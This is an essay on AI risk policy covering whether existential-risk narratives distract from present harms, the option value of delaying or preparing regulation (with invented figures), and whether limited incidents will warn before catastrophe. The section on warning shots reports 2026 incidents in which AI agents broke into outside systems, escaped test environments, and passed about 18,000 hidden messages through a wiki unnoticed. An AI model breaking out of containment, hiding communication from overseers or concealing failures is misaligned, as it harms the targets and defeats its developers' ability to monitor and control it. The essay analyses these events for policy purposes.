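*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments on how such narratives affect ordinary people's concerns. The 10,800 participants, from the United States and Britain, read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They then reported how worried they were about various dangers.

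Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it but didn't reduce their concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. In every case, they worried much more about the present harms. This is good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide up, at least right after reading a headline, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage.

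*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible. Regulators with few inspectors do have to choose what to inspect.

Recent lawmaking gives little support to this version of the claim. In 2025 California's legislature passed both SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and a law on companion chatbots, which some parents blame for harming their children. The European Union's AI Act covers both software that screens job applicants and the most capable general-purpose models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on job screening and similar uses, but it cited unfinished technical standards and the burden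 on businesses.

Warnings of extinction may not be effective at getting attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns built on existential risk had not produced lasting public involvement, and that concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. If so, campaigners who want action on catastrophic risk have their own reason to talk about present harms.

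Work on present AI harms often also helps with future catastrophic risks. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that addressing one concern about AI usually helps with others, and misuse is the clearest case. To catch customers writing malicious software today, a company needs the same staff, logs and account checks it would need to catch someone planning a far worse attack. With misalignment, the training flaw that makes a chatbot flatter its users is related to, but milder than, the one that makes an agent falsify its records. The overlap is not complete, since auditing hiring software does nothing to prevent a pandemic.

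Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more serious conflict, which is about policy. If governments allowed only a few licensed companies to build powerful models, they could watch those companies more easily, but the companies would also gain market power. For people who worry most about inequality and corporate power, a measure against catastrophe would then worsen the problems they care about. This is an argument against certain measures, and its strength does not depend on whether anyone mentions extinction.

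### Whether early rules would be wrong and hard to undo

The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act early, or leave society unprepared if they wait for conclusive evidence.

Some early rules for digital technology were mistaken. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, arguing that the software would help criminals, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action undid the restrictions after years of dispute, and encryption now protects online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan use this history as a warning against restricting AI models, but it is also a case in which the government was able to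 reverse its mistake.

Economists have a precise account of why waiting can be valuable. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area, for example by damming a valley, when people might later learn that the area was worth more than they had thought. Building the dam would remove the chance to act on that knowledge, a loss that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. In the same year Claude Henry showed that a planner who replaces uncertain future outcomes with their average will choose the irreversible option too often.

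Suppose a government is considering a strict licensing rule for frontier models. All the figures are invented:

- For the next five years the models are harmless. After that, there is a 10% chance that they are dangerous.
- If they are dangerous and no safeguards are working, they do $1,000 billion of damage a year for five years.
- The rule costs $100 billion in lost benefits in each five-year period, and nobody can repeal it.
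- At the end of the first five years, researchers find out whether the models are dangerous.

Passing the rule now costs $200 billion for certain, while never passing it has an expected cost of $500 billion (10% of $5,000 billion). A government that compared only those two options would pass the rule now. But if it waits for the researchers' answer, it pays $100 billion only in the 10% of cases where the models are dangerous, so its expected cost is $10 billion, far less than with either of the other options.

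This calculation assumes that safeguards work on the day the government orders them. Suppose instead that they take *L* years to start working. The damage continues in the meantime, so the expected cost of waiting becomes

10% × (100 + 1,000*L*) = 10 + 100*L* billion dollars.

| Years that safeguards need | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of passing the rule now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $200 billion |
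| 1 | $110 billion | $200 billion |
| 2 | $210 billion | $200 billion |
| 4 | $410 billion | $200 billion |

Passing the rule now costs the same in every row because the five harmless years are long enough to prepare the safeguards. It becomes cheaper than waiting once the safeguards take more than about 23 months to prepare, even though the danger is no more likely and no closer.

The comparison also depends on the rule being permanent. If the rule expired after five years unless legislators renewed it, its expected cost would be $100 billion plus 10% of another $100 billion, or $110 billion. Acting would then be cheaper whenever safeguards needed more than a year. So the worry that rules will become entrenched is a good reason to give them expiry dates.

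A government can also prepare without passing the rule. Suppose the safeguards would take four years to put in place, and spending $20 billion now on inspectors, testing methods and draft rules would cut this to six months. The expected cost is then $20 billion plus 10% of $600 billion, or $80 billion. That is less than the expected cost of either passing the rule now or waiting without preparing.

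*Radical Optionality* argues for something like this, with governments building up their ability to respond before they know what the response should be. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, finds the case compelling on a few assumptions. One is that there is a real possibility that AI will, within ten years, transform society as much as the industrial revolution did. Another is that nobody knows what risks such AI would bring. Someone who rejects the first assumption should put the 10% much lower, which would also lower the amount worth spending on preparation.

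The example also favors waiting by assuming that researchers will have the answer after five years. They will have it only if someone pays them to look for it and companies let them see the models. If the evidence comes from the damage itself, waiting is hardly different from never acting.

Arrow and Fisher's argument also applies to companies. They urged caution about building the dam because the valley would be hard to restore. A licensing law is hard to repeal, but a company cannot recall a dangerous model once anyone can download it. Their reasoning would favour delaying that release as well as the law.

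Safeguards against both misuse and misalignment vary in how long they take to put in place. For misuse, a company can change its own filters within weeks, so detailed rules about filters can wait for better evidence. But systems for checking DNA orders across many countries take years to set up, as does the capacity to make vaccines quickly. For misalignment, a developer can cut a test off from the internet in an afternoon, but nobody knows how long it will take to learn how to reliably give AI systems the goals their developers intend. The claim that early rules do more harm than good is therefore more convincing for measures that can be adopted quickly later than for slow ones.

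### Whether a smaller incident will come first

People often expect a limited disaster to persuade governments to act before an unlimited one happens. The 2026 incidents are the best test of this expectation so far, because companies and the press treated them as warnings at the time. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot.

The first signs of trouble did not serve as warnings. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* reports that two earlier incidents, one in May involving the software service RubyGems and a June breach of an Australian government health portal, came to light only later. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that OpenAI agents had also been using an obscure German wiki as a message board since May. Outside researchers found about 18,000 of their messages there in September.

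OpenAI missed signs inside its own systems in July. ITPro reports that the agents used one internal service so heavily that it broke down, and that the security staff who investigated locked the service without realising the scale of what was going on. OpenAI later admitted that early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

Once the attack was public, companies reacted within weeks. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had reached outside networks during tests. OpenAI promised to isolate its test environments better, restrict internet access and spend more computing power on monitoring its models' reasoning. In September, it disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and announced a system for reporting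 such incidents (The Indian Express, *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*). By then, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all calling for slower development.

However, development did not slow much. OpenAI and Anthropic released their most advanced models less than two months after the attack became public, CBS News reports. Public authorities took longer than the companies to respond. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The EU already requires developers to report serious incidents, but LawAI warns that the duty has important gaps and similar incidents could go unreported.

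The warnings therefore did prompt action, faster from the companies than from governments, and mostly on the weakness that the attack had exposed. That is better than the response to many early warnings about the climate, which led to almost no action. Whether this response is fast enough depends on how soon a larger incident might follow. Suppose, with invented figures, that serious but limited incidents happen on average once a year and catastrophes once every 20 years. People who expect a warning would then have about a 95% chance (1/1.05) of getting one before a catastrophe.

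Getting a warning is easier than responding to it in time. If the response takes five years to become effective, the chance that a catastrophe happens first, with or without a warning, is about 26%. If the response takes one year, the chance is about 9%. The likelihood of a warning is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the speed of the response.

The July attack gives some support to Kapoor and Narayanan's continuity hypothesis, because the agents were clumsy and the damage was limited. But the May and June incidents remained unknown for months, although those agents were presumably no more skilful. The public record contains only the incidents that somebody noticed, and these will become a less reliable guide to the rest as agents get better at hiding. A developer who trains away the visible failures could also make the problem look smaller than it is.

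There is even less reason to expect a useful warning before misuse. A group planning to release a pathogen does not need to start with a small attack, which would alert the police. People can also misread a warning. In June 1994, nine months before its attack on the Tokyo underground, Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. The police suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims, and the cult remained free. Hugging Face also did not know that OpenAI's models were responsible for the break-in when it reported it to the police in July 2026.

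Some people would instead wait to work on AI risks until AI can do everything a human can. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside give three replies in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Human-level AI may not be far away, since many leading researchers expect it fairly soon. Waiting until the last moment to begin work on the risks would mean starting too late, just as it would have been a mistake to wait for a full understanding of COVID-19 before taking precautions. And a system that can hack computers or help make a biological weapon is a serious threat even if it lacks other human abilities.

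The last part has held up best. In 2023 a critic could say that AI did neither of those things well. By 2026 agents were breaking into companies, though most still had no body and could not do physical tasks such as ironing. A test of whether AI matches people at everything would have missed the abilities that matter most for misuse. The comparison with COVID-19 is weaker, because hospitals were already full of patients by early 2020, and nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe. The overview's first point depends on forecasts, but a reader who distrusts them can still accept the other two.

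### Measures that make sense either way

Narayanan and Kapoor share more views with people who fear superintelligence than their essay's title suggests. In 2025 they were working on a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats are a valid worry and that he is glad people research them.

They call some policies "no regret" because these would help whether AI turned out to be normal or not:

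- **Finding out what is happening.** Developers of high-stakes systems would have to be open about them and report harmful events. The law would protect employees who speak out and outside researchers who test models, and governments would build early warning systems.
- **Defences against particular attacks.** Companies that make DNA to order would screen those orders better, and hospitals, schools and power grids would get help finding weaknesses in their software before attackers do.
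- **Control of AI agents.** Governments would make companies liable for what their agents do and set standards for how companies organise their safety work. More money would go into research on containing agents and into making the known techniques easy to use.

The first group is useful even to somebody who thinks the danger is decades away, because it would supply evidence for deciding whether to wait. The second would also limit the damage from criminals who do not use AI, so better screening of DNA orders is worth having regardless. The July incidents are most relevant to the third. Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack if OpenAI had used them.

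The two camps disagree about measures that would help in one future and do harm in the other. Narayanan and Kapoor would encourage models that anyone can download, because these spread power and give defenders better tools. For people who expect AI systems to resist human control, each release creates copies that nobody can switch off. That camp favors limits on who may build powerful models, which Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. They argue that such limits would gain at most a few months before others caught up, and that enforcing them would require ever more intrusive powers. They accept that a short delay could be useful if defenders used it to prepare. The calculation about lead times supports this point, since a few months are most useful to people who have already done the slow work.

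Both camps support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, but in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were still waiting for concrete federal action on them. They blame the federal government's difficulty passing laws and coordinating its agencies, and add that restricting a few AI companies is politically easier than strengthening hospitals, schools and power grids.
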